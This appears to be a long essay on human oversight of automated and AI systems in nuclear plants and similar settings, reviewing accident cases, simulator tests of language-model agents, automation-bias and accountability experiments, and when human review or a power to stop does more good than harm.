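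Reactor crews can also lose control during a handover. At Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, staff did not properly complete a switch from automatic to manual rod control, and power rose too high in about 40 seconds. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, use this example to argue that a highly automated reactor is acceptable only if the risk of passing control between person and machine is acceptable too. The software might signal for help too late, or a person might take over before understanding the state of the plant. But they assume that a person will stay in or on the loop, so they do not consider whether having no handover might be safer.

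In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) cites the 737 MAX as an example of what can happen when people are overlooked because of faith in technology. Bye, who works at the Halden project in Norway, which studies control rooms, concludes that people must stay in the loop because some design assumptions will always turn out to be wrong. The MAX crashes are better evidence for the criticism of Boeing than for that conclusion. If the aircraft's MCAS software had compared both sensors and switched itself off when they disagreed, as it does now, neither crew would have needed to intervene.

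### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Counting the cases would reveal very little about whether people help more often than they harm, because investigators write long reports mainly about events that ended badly or nearly did.

Suppose that an industry has 1,000 faults that nobody planned for. The equipment handles 900 by itself, people rescue the situation in 80, and people make it worse in 20. Investigators publish detailed reports only on those 20 failures and the 10 most dramatic rescues. Readers would find twice as many failures as rescues, although people helped four times as often as they harmed. If investigators preferred stories of heroism, the reports would instead exaggerate how often people help. Either way, they would omit the 900 faults that the equipment handled by itself.

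In November 2006, four months after the Forsmark incident, a transformer exploded at another Swedish reactor, Ringhals 3. Burning oil spread the fire to the area around the main transformer. The diesel generators started, the reactor tripped and every safety system worked as expected. SKI and SSI give the event one paragraph, and few people outside the industry have heard of it.

Several of the famous accidents also had a quieter twin:

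- In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had the same kind of reactor as Three Mile Island. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. But the reactor was at only 9 per cent power, and they found the valve after about 20 minutes, so the fuel came to no harm.
- The Lion Air aircraft had the same sensor fault on its previous flight. An off-duty pilot was riding in the cockpit, the crew switched off the motor that MCAS was using, and they landed safely at their destination.
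- Before Flight 447, more than a dozen crews on the same family of Airbus aircraft had lost their speed readings in cruise and kept control.
- The fault in the Qantas air-data unit occurred on two other flights, and neither aircraft dived.

Pilots can usually cope when speed readings fail, judging by the earlier flights as well as Flight 447. Flight 447 alone would suggest that they cannot. Similar flights that ended safely are also more useful than the accidents for finding out what helps crews cope, such as a third pilot with no other duties.

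Even with complete records, investigators could count a rescue only by judging what would have happened if nobody had acted. The company and the regulator made that judgement for Forsmark and found a good safety margin, but nobody does so for most events. An operator who notices a drifting gauge and has it replaced may have prevented an accident, but the plant will record only a repair.

Investigators can sometimes calculate how often equipment fails because its operating hours are recorded. The ATSB found three cases of the data fault in more than 128 million hours of operation, and one dive caused by the software flaw in more than 28 million flight hours. Nobody keeps a similar count of the occasions on which a person could have intervened.

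### How AI has done on plant faults

Simulators avoid these problems because researchers can choose the faults and repeat them. Recent tests of AI have used simulators, but none comes close to showing whether software can replace a crew in an emergency that nobody planned for.

The most relevant test comes from *OperAItor* (2026), which describes a framework for evaluating language-model agents on a simulated chemical plant that makes acetone. The plant has eight automatic control loops, 22 alarms and five running pumps, each with a standby. With no agent, 18 of the fault scenarios ended with the plant stopping, at a total cost of $399,000. Agents built on three small models (GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B) cut the number of stops to between five and eight and recovered 52 to 66 per cent of that cost.

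This is a good result for small models, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better. But the score measures lost production. The simulated plant has 11 independent safety functions, and a stop is often the safe outcome. A crew that shut the plant down at the first sign of trouble would score badly but might have made the right choice. The total also does not separate faults that the agents had information about from faults that were new to them.

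Work on reactors has tested narrower skills. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o was given readings from a simulated test rig for small-reactor cooling systems and asked to help an operator bring the system from idle to generating power. The model flagged inconsistent readings, such as a negative flow rate, and asked for more information when the situation was ambiguous. Catching a negative flow rate is useful but fairly easy, because the number is obviously suspicious. At Three Mile Island, the rising water level was believable, and the operators went wrong by misunderstanding what it meant.

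*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) tests models on the exam for American reactor operators and treats a passing score as evidence that a model could work as a "digital co-pilot" beside a licensed person. Human candidates must also pass an operating test, partly on a simulator, because knowing how a reactor works is different from running one while alarms are sounding. In *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026), language models play the members of a control-room crew so that analysts can estimate how real crews make mistakes. Comparing the results with past accidents, as the study does, is a sensible way to check a model of human behaviour. It would be a poor test of coping with the unexpected, since a language model's training data almost certainly includes accounts of Three Mile Island.

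No published trial appears to have tested an AI agent and licensed crews on the same unlisted reactor faults. Claims that either people or software handle such faults better therefore go beyond the evidence.

### A trial that would settle it

Researchers could run the comparison on a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's control room and its physics. An independent team would prepare the faults and keep them secret from the crews and the agent's developers. A computer could generate some of the faults by choosing several components at random to fail, so the test would not depend entirely on what the team could imagine.

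Each fault would run four times: with nobody acting, with a licensed crew, with an AI agent alone, and with a crew advised by the agent. The run with nobody acting matters because the equipment may not need help, as at Forsmark. In perhaps a third of the faults, the right course should be to leave the automation alone, so that the trial would also catch the mistake made at Three Mile Island. The main score would be whether the fuel was damaged. A second score would count the runs in which intervening left the plant worse off than doing nothing.

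The trial would have to be large. If crews lost the core in 10 per cent of runs and the agent in 5 per cent, researchers would need about 430 runs by each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Forty crews facing 11 faults each would provide that many crew runs, but a careful study would use more because runs by the same crew tend to resemble each other.

If the agent clearly outperformed the crews, the argument that people are needed to handle unforeseen failures would be much weaker, at least for control-room decisions, and the case for a human decision-maker would then depend mainly on accountability. If the crews did better, the argument from unforeseen failures would have the direct evidence it now lacks. If the advised crews did worse than the agent alone, keeping a person in the loop would reduce safety, and its supporters would need to justify that. No result would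 settle who should repair a flooded plant, because a simulator cannot test whether anyone would be there to do physical work such as carrying cable.

Even a perfect test score would not rule out rare errors. If an agent had no failures in 430 runs, researchers could be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about once in 140 runs. Bye argues that nuclear control needs failure rates of around one in a million, which would take about three million runs without a failure to demonstrate. An agent might complete that many on a fast simulator, but a human crew could not. Swain and Guttmann estimated that crews fail about once in 1,000 times even after half an hour. If the automatic trip and the emergency pumps remained as backup, an agent that took over only the crew's work could therefore fail far more often than once in a million runs and still be safer than the people it replaced.

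## What experiments show about people who supervise automation

Most plants that use more software will still have people supervising it. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that engineers automate the tasks they understand well and leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators then have the hardest work in the plant but have lost the daily practice that would have prepared them for it.

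An experienced operator who controls a process by hand can change its output smoothly with few movements. After years of watching an automatic controller do this, she may overshoot and make the process oscillate, and then she cannot easily tell whether the oscillation comes from the original fault or from her own corrections. She will also know less about the current state of the plant. Bainbridge mentions operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly from a machine doesn't have that time, and something has probably already gone wrong.

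Research from 1950 suggested that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Some plants make operators write down the readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge called checking a computer's decisions "an impossible task". A company installs the computer because it can process more information faster than a person can. The operator therefore cannot repeat its reasoning in time to check it, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

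Training does not easily solve these problems. Companies teach operators to follow procedures, then rely on their intelligence in situations the procedures don't cover. The most reliable plants may need to spend the most on training, because their operators get the least practice. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that the usual remedies of training, procedures and design can also worsen the problems they are supposed to solve.

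Bainbridge reasoned mainly from earlier research on skill and attention. Psychologists have since measured how often people who supervise automation miss its mistakes.

### Missed faults and bad advice

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran many of the best-known experiments on automation bias in the 1990s. *Automation*, a final report Skitka wrote for NASA, describes one in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator on a desktop computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a set of gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point.

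Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave wrong advice on another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake but that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, or 41 per cent, compared with 0.18, or 3 per cent, for students without an aid. (Skitka's discussion gives the first group's accuracy as 65 per cent, but an average of 2.44 misses works out at 59.) When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, or 65 per cent, even though an accurate instrument on the same screen contradicted it. Almost a quarter of them followed it all six times.

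The aid still helped overall, because it prevented more ordinary mistakes than it introduced new ones. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it.

Another experiment, with 144 students, tested ways to reduce automation bias. Some students worked alone and others in pairs, with both members responsible for monitoring. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six pieces of bad advice. Having a second person made no significant difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify every recommendation or showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining automation bias to them beforehand reduced the bad advice they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 pieces out of six, but didn't reduce the number of events they missed.

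The co-pilots in this experiment were also doing multiplication problems, which simulated their other cockpit duties. A second person with no other task might have caught more. But control-room staff also have other work, so a second signature on a form may add less protection than it appears to.

Skitka also looked at why people follow bad advice. Seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The researchers told them how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would shut down. With both sources in view, the students showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka took this to mean that people in the simulator had mostly failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and trusting the computer more.

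Experienced pilots make similar mistakes. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes simulator research in which pilots said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, then did so when one appeared. Asking staff whether they would check the software is therefore a poor way to find out whether they do.

### Whether people check more when they have to answer for it

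If people miss faults because they do not look, they might look more carefully if they expect to justify their decisions. This is a practical reason to name an accountable person, and it could hold even if nobody cared about blame. Skitka found some indirect support for this effect in the experiment with 80 students. Those who said the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

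Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the idea directly in a 2000 study using a similar flight task. They told some students beforehand that they would have to justify their performance, either overall or on a particular part of the task. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed less bad advice. Those who expected to answer for other things, such as their response speed or how well they tracked the target, did not get this benefit.

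If managers at a power plant question a shift supervisor about every hour of lost output but never ask how she checked the software's recommendations, they have made her accountable for production. The experiment gives no reason to expect that this will lead her to catch more of the software's errors.

*Automation Bias*, a flight simulator study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability on the pilots had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

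This has at least two possible explanations. Airline pilots already answer for their passengers' lives and their own licences, so expecting to justify themselves to a researcher may have added little to their sense of accountability. Or conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, without either causing the other. The researchers could not assign pilots at random to feel accountable, and they made this comparison only after seeing the results, so it cannot show that a company would reduce errors by encouraging pilots to feel accountable.

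Stein writes that a personal sense of accountability reduced both kinds of error, while procedural compliance alone did not protect people in the same way. He cites the 2000 experiment, but it found a benefit from accountability that the researchers imposed. The finding about a personal sense of accountability comes from the study of pilots.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two studies of accountability in people who work with automation: the 2000 experiment and Shah and Bliss's *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017). In the 2017 study, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with help from an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those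 whom the researchers held accountable.

Wilkins also tried to create accountability without an authority figure in the room. He told 20 people that someone would interview them after a computer game and told another 20 that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in their scores and in how much they shared with an automated partner. It is unclear whether accountability caused these differences, because the groups did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions.

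Wider research on accountability mostly did not involve machines. According to a 1999 review that Wilkins summarises, accountability seems to help most when people find out before making a decision that they will have to explain themselves, and do not know what their audience thinks. If an operator's manager openly favours the new software, the operator can prepare for questions by agreeing with the software, which is easier than checking it.

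### Better in routine work, worse after a failure

A meta-analysis published in 2014 bears on whether a more capable system makes a supervisor's job safer. It combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or took over a later stage. The stages were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

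For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by how well people performed with them, then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how far the two rankings agree. Tau is +1 if performance improves with every increase in automation, −1 if it worsens with every increase, and around 0 if there is no pattern.

People tended to do better at routine work as automation increased, with an average correlation of +0.51 across 16 experiments. But when the automation failed completely and they had to do the task by hand, those who had worked with more automation tended to do worse, with an average of −0.34 across nine experiments. People also tended to understand less of what was happening as automation increased, with an average of −0.29. The researchers called this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because the tallest trees have the furthest to fall.

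The trade-off was sharper in the six experiments where the more automated system chose an action and the less automated one only supplied information. The averages were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, but the −0.90 is weak evidence because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. If the pattern holds, a plant that replaced software that forecasts reactor power with software that recommends what to do about it might see its operators perform better in routine work but worse after a breakdown.

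The trade-off sometimes favours more automation. In an invented example, operators with a highly automated system make errors in 1 per cent of routine tasks and 40 per cent of tasks after a failure. With a simpler system, they make errors in 3 per cent of routine tasks and 20 per cent of tasks after a failure. If all errors are equally harmful, the more automated system is better as long as it fails in fewer than about one task in 11. If an error after a failure does 100 times as much harm as a routine one, that threshold falls to about one task in 1,000. A licensee therefore needs to know how often its automation fails, how much harm follows and how well its operators cope.

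### Licensed crews in a full simulator

Most of the people in those 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the results applied to real control rooms, partly because of research in the Halden project's control-room simulator. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) lists studies there going back to 1997, on subjects such as trust in automation, automated procedures and teamwork.

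In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators performing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator. They reported that the predicted trade-off did not appear.

Three of the four researchers behind the meta-analysis helped write a reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. In it, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected that the simulator study had used an unsuitable kind of automation and had not measured routine performance separately. They also criticised how it assessed the operators' awareness of the situation, and argued that the operators' own ratings partly supported the lumberjack effect. They suspected that the study was too small to detect the effect.

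The concern about sample size is reasonable, because licensed crews are scarce and expensive, which keeps studies small. If ten crews each worked with two systems, and the true difference in their scores was half a standard deviation, the study would detect it less than a third of the time. It would need about 34 crews to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A small study that finds no significant difference therefore does not rule out a trade-off large enough to matter.

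Training could also explain why the students and the operators differed. Operators regularly practise emergencies on a simulator, including ones in which equipment fails. None of the 18 earlier experiments exposed people to automation failures during training. The meta-analysis found no sign that experts were less affected than novices, but three experiments with experts are too few to settle the question.

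Teamwork is another possibility. A control-room crew has assigned roles and has trained together, unlike the pairs of students in Skitka's study, who had just met. Skitka's results show that a second person does not automatically help, but they are weak evidence of how an established crew performs. To find out, researchers would have to test the same operators alone and in crews, on the same faults.

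The tasks also differed. In a laboratory, one piece of software may do nearly all the work, so its failure disrupts the whole task at once. In a power plant, one controller can fail while hundreds of other systems keep working and the crew follows a procedure. Responding to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, because their parts interact in ways that nobody can predict from the parts alone. If so, even a very large experiment with a simple task might not show what would happen in a control room. In 2024 they added that experimenters often have too simple an idea of automation failure, and they used airline accidents to illustrate how complicated real failures can be.

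Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, also found benefits from automation in a complicated job, railway signalling. Participants controlled simulated trains with low, medium or high automation. Their perceived workload fell as automation increased, both in normal running and during disruption, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level. These results cover disruption to the trains, which is a different test from a failure of the software that routes them.

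The US regulator, the NRC, has tried to connect the two kinds of research. It ran three large experiments in which novices did common control-room tasks, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. The same approach could show whether the trade-off found in students also occurs in people who have run a reactor.

The evidence for the trade-off is fairly good for simple tasks but inconclusive for nuclear crews. Jamieson and Skraaning's results are a reason not to assume that licensed operators will fail whenever their automation does, but the results are too weak to justify assuming that operators will cope.

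### Experts checking AI advice

The most direct evidence on how experts respond to wrong AI advice comes from medicine, because researchers can give doctors written cases with known answers. Stein, who works on nuclear policy at the Breakthrough Institute, uses this evidence to consider what might happen if nuclear regulators relied on AI to review safety documents.

In a 2023 trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed patients with sudden breathing failure. Accurate advice from an AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with an explanation. The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, and these reduced accuracy by 11.3 points. Explanations should have helped the clinicians notice the bias, but accuracy was still 9.1 points below its starting level when they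 were added, and the improvement over biased advice alone was not statistically significant.

If the advice came without an explanation and right and wrong diagnoses mattered equally, such a tool would help on average as long as it was biased in fewer than about one case in five. A hospital might accept that, but a nuclear regulator might not, because one mistake in its review could affect every reactor of the same design.

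Experience only partly protects people against wrong automated advice. In another 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent.

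More recent trials have used language models. In 2025, Ethan Goh and colleagues showed doctors a video of one of two patients with chest pain and asked for their decisions, then let them revise their answers with help from GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47 to 65 per cent for one patient and from 63 to 80 per cent for the other. The researchers did not plant errors in the model's advice, so the trial did not test how well doctors catch bad advice.

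Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that included how to evaluate its answers. The doctors could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors' diagnostic scores averaged 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors who received advice without planted errors. General training in AI therefore did not make the doctors reliable checkers of its advice.

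The doctors in these trials knew their patients were imaginary, and models have improved since. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be more convincing. No published experiment appears to have tested reactor operators or nuclear regulators in the same way. Regulators have months to review a design, which should help, but Stein warns that people can use those months to get used to software that is nearly always right.

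### What a named person can be expected to catch

Naming an accountable person should help most when somebody could catch the error by looking. Skitka's students had an accurate gauge on the same screen as the bad advice and could read it in a second or two. A shift supervisor is in a similar position if software recommends starting a pump and an independent indicator shows the pump is already running.

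Holding a supervisor accountable cannot help much if she has no independent information or would need hours to repeat the software's calculation, because she may try harder and still be unable to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. She might reject more recommendations to protect herself, but this would be safer only if the software was wrong more often than she was. In the worst case, she would become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who is blamed for the failure of a system she had little control over.

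What people are accountable for also matters over longer periods. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people. Some were accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts, others for the quality of their reasoning, and others for both. Those accountable for accuracy became more accurate than those accountable only for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those accountable for their reasoning were better at sharing knowledge that helped others.

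The forecasters did not supervise a machine, and they regularly learned whether they had been right. A supervisor usually gets much less feedback. If software makes one bad recommendation in 1,000 and she reviews 20 a week, she will see a bad one about once a year, and may never learn that she missed it. Holding her accountable only for results would reward or blame her largely for luck, unless her employer occasionally planted errors to see whether she caught them.

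The effect of accountability may also fade. The students in Skitka's first experiment supervised the aid for little more than an hour, whereas an operator may sign for the same software's recommendations every day for ten years. Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long the benefits of accountability last.

Even a lasting improvement would leave many errors. Suppose software makes 10,000 recommendations a year, ten of them dangerous. A supervisor who followed bad advice as often as Skitka's students did would approve six or seven of the ten. If accountability reduced that rate from 65 to 40 per cent, she would still approve four. A licensee would need other protection against those four, and could not claim in its safety analysis that a named supervisor would stop them.

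## What a human decision-maker needs in order to be accountable

A supervisor who approves a dangerous recommendation may have been careless, or she may never have had a fair chance to notice the danger. Which is true depends largely on how her employer set up the job.

Suppose a program controls the level in a plant's cooling-water tank and one night starts draining the tank by mistake. The licensee has named a shift supervisor as the person who must stop it. She does not stop it, the pumps that draw on the tank run dry, and an inspector asks her to explain. Several answers would excuse her:

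- The stop switch on her panel did not work.
- Her display showed a full tank.
- The alarm sounded ten seconds before the pumps ran dry.
- She was in the fifteenth hour of her shift because her manager had refused to send a replacement.

To be accountable, a human decision-maker needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough time, and self-control. Someone who lacks any of these may still be able to explain what happened, but it would be unfair to punish her for it.

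The decision-maker also needs the will to do the job, though for a different reason. If she had everything else she needed and did not bother to look, she would deserve more blame. But blaming her afterwards would not undo the harm, so the plant needs people who care enough to check.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give nearly the same list in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that oversight is effective only if the person has causal power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. On their definition, the first three also make someone morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has those intentions. They treat time pressure as weakening knowledge and power, but a plant has good reason to list time separately, because engineers can measure it in minutes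 and test it on a simulator.

The definition works better for checking a job before an accident than for judging blame after one. A supervisor who arrives drunk lacks self-control when the tank drains, so by this definition she is not responsible for failing to stop it. Most people would still blame her for coming to work drunk.

To have power over an automated decision, a person needs decision authority as well as working controls. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person make a difference. For example, a supervisor has a pseudo-option if she may reject the software's recommendations but her managers always reinstate them.

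Lacking a real choice also changes how people see their own role. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw an AI system and a drone crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These findings describe participants' impressions rather than what they knew or could do, but a supervisor who feels she affects nothing has little reason to keep watching.

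An employer can also weaken a decision-maker's will to intervene. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must hire the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness. A shift supervisor has a similar conflict if her bonus depends on the plant's output. Accountability can also discourage her from intervening if she has to write a report whenever she overrides the software but never when she follows it. A licensee could reduce that pressure by also asking her to explain a random sample of the recommendations she accepted.

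### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the best-known philosophical account of meaningful human control. It starts from Fischer and Ravizza's idea that people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Applying this idea to people and machines working together gives two tests, called tracking and tracing.

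Suppose a program decides whether to lower reactor power when one of the main coolant pumps starts to vibrate. The cause might be a worn bearing, which could seize and cut the flow of coolant, or a loose sensor, which is harmless.

To pass the tracking test, the program has to respond to the relevant facts and the relevant people's reasons, and it would have to respond differently if either changed. For example, it should lower power for a worn bearing but hold power steady for a loose sensor. If the managers wanted more caution because another pump was under repair, the program should act sooner.

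A good track record is not enough to pass. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow in the background. The pump program could go wrong in the same way. If every bearing failure in its training records happened in summer, it might have learned to react to warm river water. It would then do well on the old records but miss a failing bearing in January.

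The tracing test requires at least one person involved in designing or using the program to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose the developer knows nobody has tested the program in cold weather, but assumes the shift supervisor will judge each case. The supervisor knows she answers for the pump, but believes the program measures bearing wear directly. The necessary understanding is split between them, so neither passes the test. Training the supervisor in the program's limits might solve this.

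Neither test requires a person to approve the decision. The person who passes the tracing test can be an engineer or a manager, so an automatic reactor trip can be under meaningful human control even when nobody is watching it. This supports designers who want people to take responsibility in advance, but it also sets them a demanding standard, because a person can sign a design document without understanding the program.

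Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss pilots, who normally leave split-second collision avoidance to a computer but can override it. They argue that a pilot should check beforehand, or have someone else check, that the system will let him do what he ought to do. Designers must make that check possible. At a power plant, a supervisor could begin her shift by confirming that she can see the vibration readings and take control from the program. If she has no way to find out, the people who designed the control room bear more of the responsibility for a later failure.

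The standard does not guarantee good decisions. A manager who knowingly set the program to ignore vibration and keep selling electricity would still have meaningful control of the program. People may also disagree about whose reasons count, since the owner wants output, the neighbours want caution and the grid operator wants warning before the power drops. At a nuclear plant, the licence partly settles this because its safety limits take priority over output.

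### Four roles for a person

A person can approve each action, watch the system and stop it if necessary, set limits beforehand, or answer for the results afterwards. The right role depends mainly on how fast the decision must be made, whether anyone can reverse it, and how much harm a mistake could do.

| Role | Speed | Reversibility | Stakes | Plant example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Slow enough for a proper check | Hard or impossible to undo | High | Restarting the reactor after an unexplained trip |
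| Watching with power to stop | Slower than the person's full response time | A safe stopping point exists throughout | Moderate or high | An automated increase in power over several hours |
| Setting limits beforehand | Too fast or too frequent for a person | Either, if engineers have tested the limits | Any level | A reactor trip, or steady control of a water level |
| Answering afterwards, with no other role | Any speed | Easy to correct | Low | Sorting routine defect reports |

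Someone has to answer afterwards for every decision in the table. Answering afterwards is enough on its own only if a mistake does little harm before anyone finds it.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose a similar scheme for power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure. They would require human approval for high-consequence steps such as restoring service after a failure, but accept full automation for tasks that people are too slow to do, such as balancing electrical loads within milliseconds. For crises they recommend a "human in command", who sets the goals and limits within which the AI works. At Three Mile Island, however, the operators made the accident worse by following a limit. They had learned never to let the pressuriser fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps. The person in command must therefore be able to change the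 limits during a crisis.

Approving every automated decision is tiring and may not catch many errors. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave specialists in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check 82 test answers graded by an AI system, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. The study was small and concerned exam marks, but a supervisor who has to approve hundreds of valve movements in a shift would probably feel much the same.

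A crew watching in real time can stop one bad valve movement without noticing that the controller has become slightly less accurate every month. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends at least two further layers of oversight. Developers or other specialists would review results over weeks and redesign or retrain the system if necessary, and compliance staff would enforce rules and contracts. It also warns that a badly designed role can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, which is Elish's complaint about moral crumple zones.

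### When human review does more good than harm

A reviewer can catch the software's mistakes but can also overrule it when it is right. An illustrative calculation shows when the benefit is larger. Let:

- p be the share of automated decisions that are wrong;
- d be the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects in time;
- f be the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overrides;
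- L1 be the loss from an uncaught error;
- L2 be the loss from a wrong override.

Review helps, on average, if

p × d × L1 > (1 − p) × f × L2

Suppose the software makes a million decisions and gets one in 1,000 wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the 1,000 errors prevents 500 losses, but she also reviews 999,000 correct decisions. If a wrong override does as much harm as an uncaught error, review does more good than harm only if she wrongly overrides fewer than about 500 decisions, or one in every 2,000 correct ones. If a wrong override only causes a safe shutdown that does a thousandth as much harm, she could override about half the correct decisions before review did more harm than good.

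The next table gives the highest value of f at which review still helps, assuming that the reviewer catches half the errors.

| Share of automated decisions that are wrong | If both losses are equal | If a wrong override costs a thousandth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (1 in 1,000) | About 0.0005 (1 in 2,000) | About 0.5 (1 in 2) |
| 0.00001 (1 in 100,000) | About 0.000005 (1 in 200,000) | About 0.005 (1 in 200) |

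If the software becomes 100 times more reliable, the reviewer has to become 100 times less likely to override it wrongly. The same reviewer, performing equally well, could therefore make weak software safer and very good software more dangerous. She may also catch a smaller share of errors as they become rarer. If she caught only 35 per cent, as Skitka's students did with bad advice, the limit on wrong overrides would fall from 1 in 2,000 to roughly 1 in 2,900.

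On balance, a power to stop the system is better than a requirement to approve every action, as long as stopping is safe and loses little output. An unnecessary stop puts the plant in a known safe state and loses some output. Rejecting a correct action may leave the plant in the condition that the action was meant to fix. Delay has the same effect if the approver is busy with another alarm and a correct action has to wait for her, whereas under a power to stop it would go ahead.

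Approval is still better for actions that cause harm immediately. If software decided to vent radioactive gas, the gas might escape before anyone could press a stop button. A person could catch almost none of these errors by stopping the system, so she has to decide before the valve opens.

The calculation leaves out the reviewer's wages and treats every error as equally harmful. It may also understate the cost of shutdowns, since each one adds stress to equipment and depends on the cooling systems working. A licensee would need its own figures for different kinds of decision.

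### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping a factory robot makes it harmless, but stopping a reactor's cooling pumps can be dangerous because they must keep removing decay heat. The operators at Three Mile Island were, in effect, using a power to stop when they cut back the emergency pumps. Their mistaken override did as much harm as a serious automatic error would have, so the stricter column of the table applies to decisions like theirs.

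Other operations have the same difficulty. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. At a chemical works, cutting off the cooling to a tank where a reaction is giving off heat could cause an explosion. Shutting down a reactor is usually the cautious choice, but it could add to the danger if several large plants shut down together, because the grid might fail and leave them running their cooling pumps on emergency generators.

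Designers can address much of this by distinguishing stopping the software from stopping the equipment. If a learning program controls the cooling pumps, its stop button should return the pumps to simple fixed logic that keeps them running. If the program moves control rods, the button might hold the rods still while leaving the protection system able to trip the reactor. US rules for new reactor types already require operators to be able to shut the reactor down immediately, but a shutdown button does not give them a safe way to disconnect a faulty pump controller.

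Sometimes every option is dangerous, as when a train has stopped in a smoke-filled tunnel. The power to stop an operation is then of little use, and the decision-maker needs enough information and authority to choose among the options.

### A time budget

A person who has to intervene must notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do, and act, all before the damage becomes serious.

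Nuclear regulators already apply this idea to operator actions. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects safety systems to start automatically for faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes. European designs commonly allow about an hour before staff have to act outside the control room, because they need time to reach the equipment. The NRC's reviewers compare the time available with the time the crew needs, and look more closely if the difference is less than 30 minutes. Half an hour is a convention, and a complicated fault may take longer to understand.

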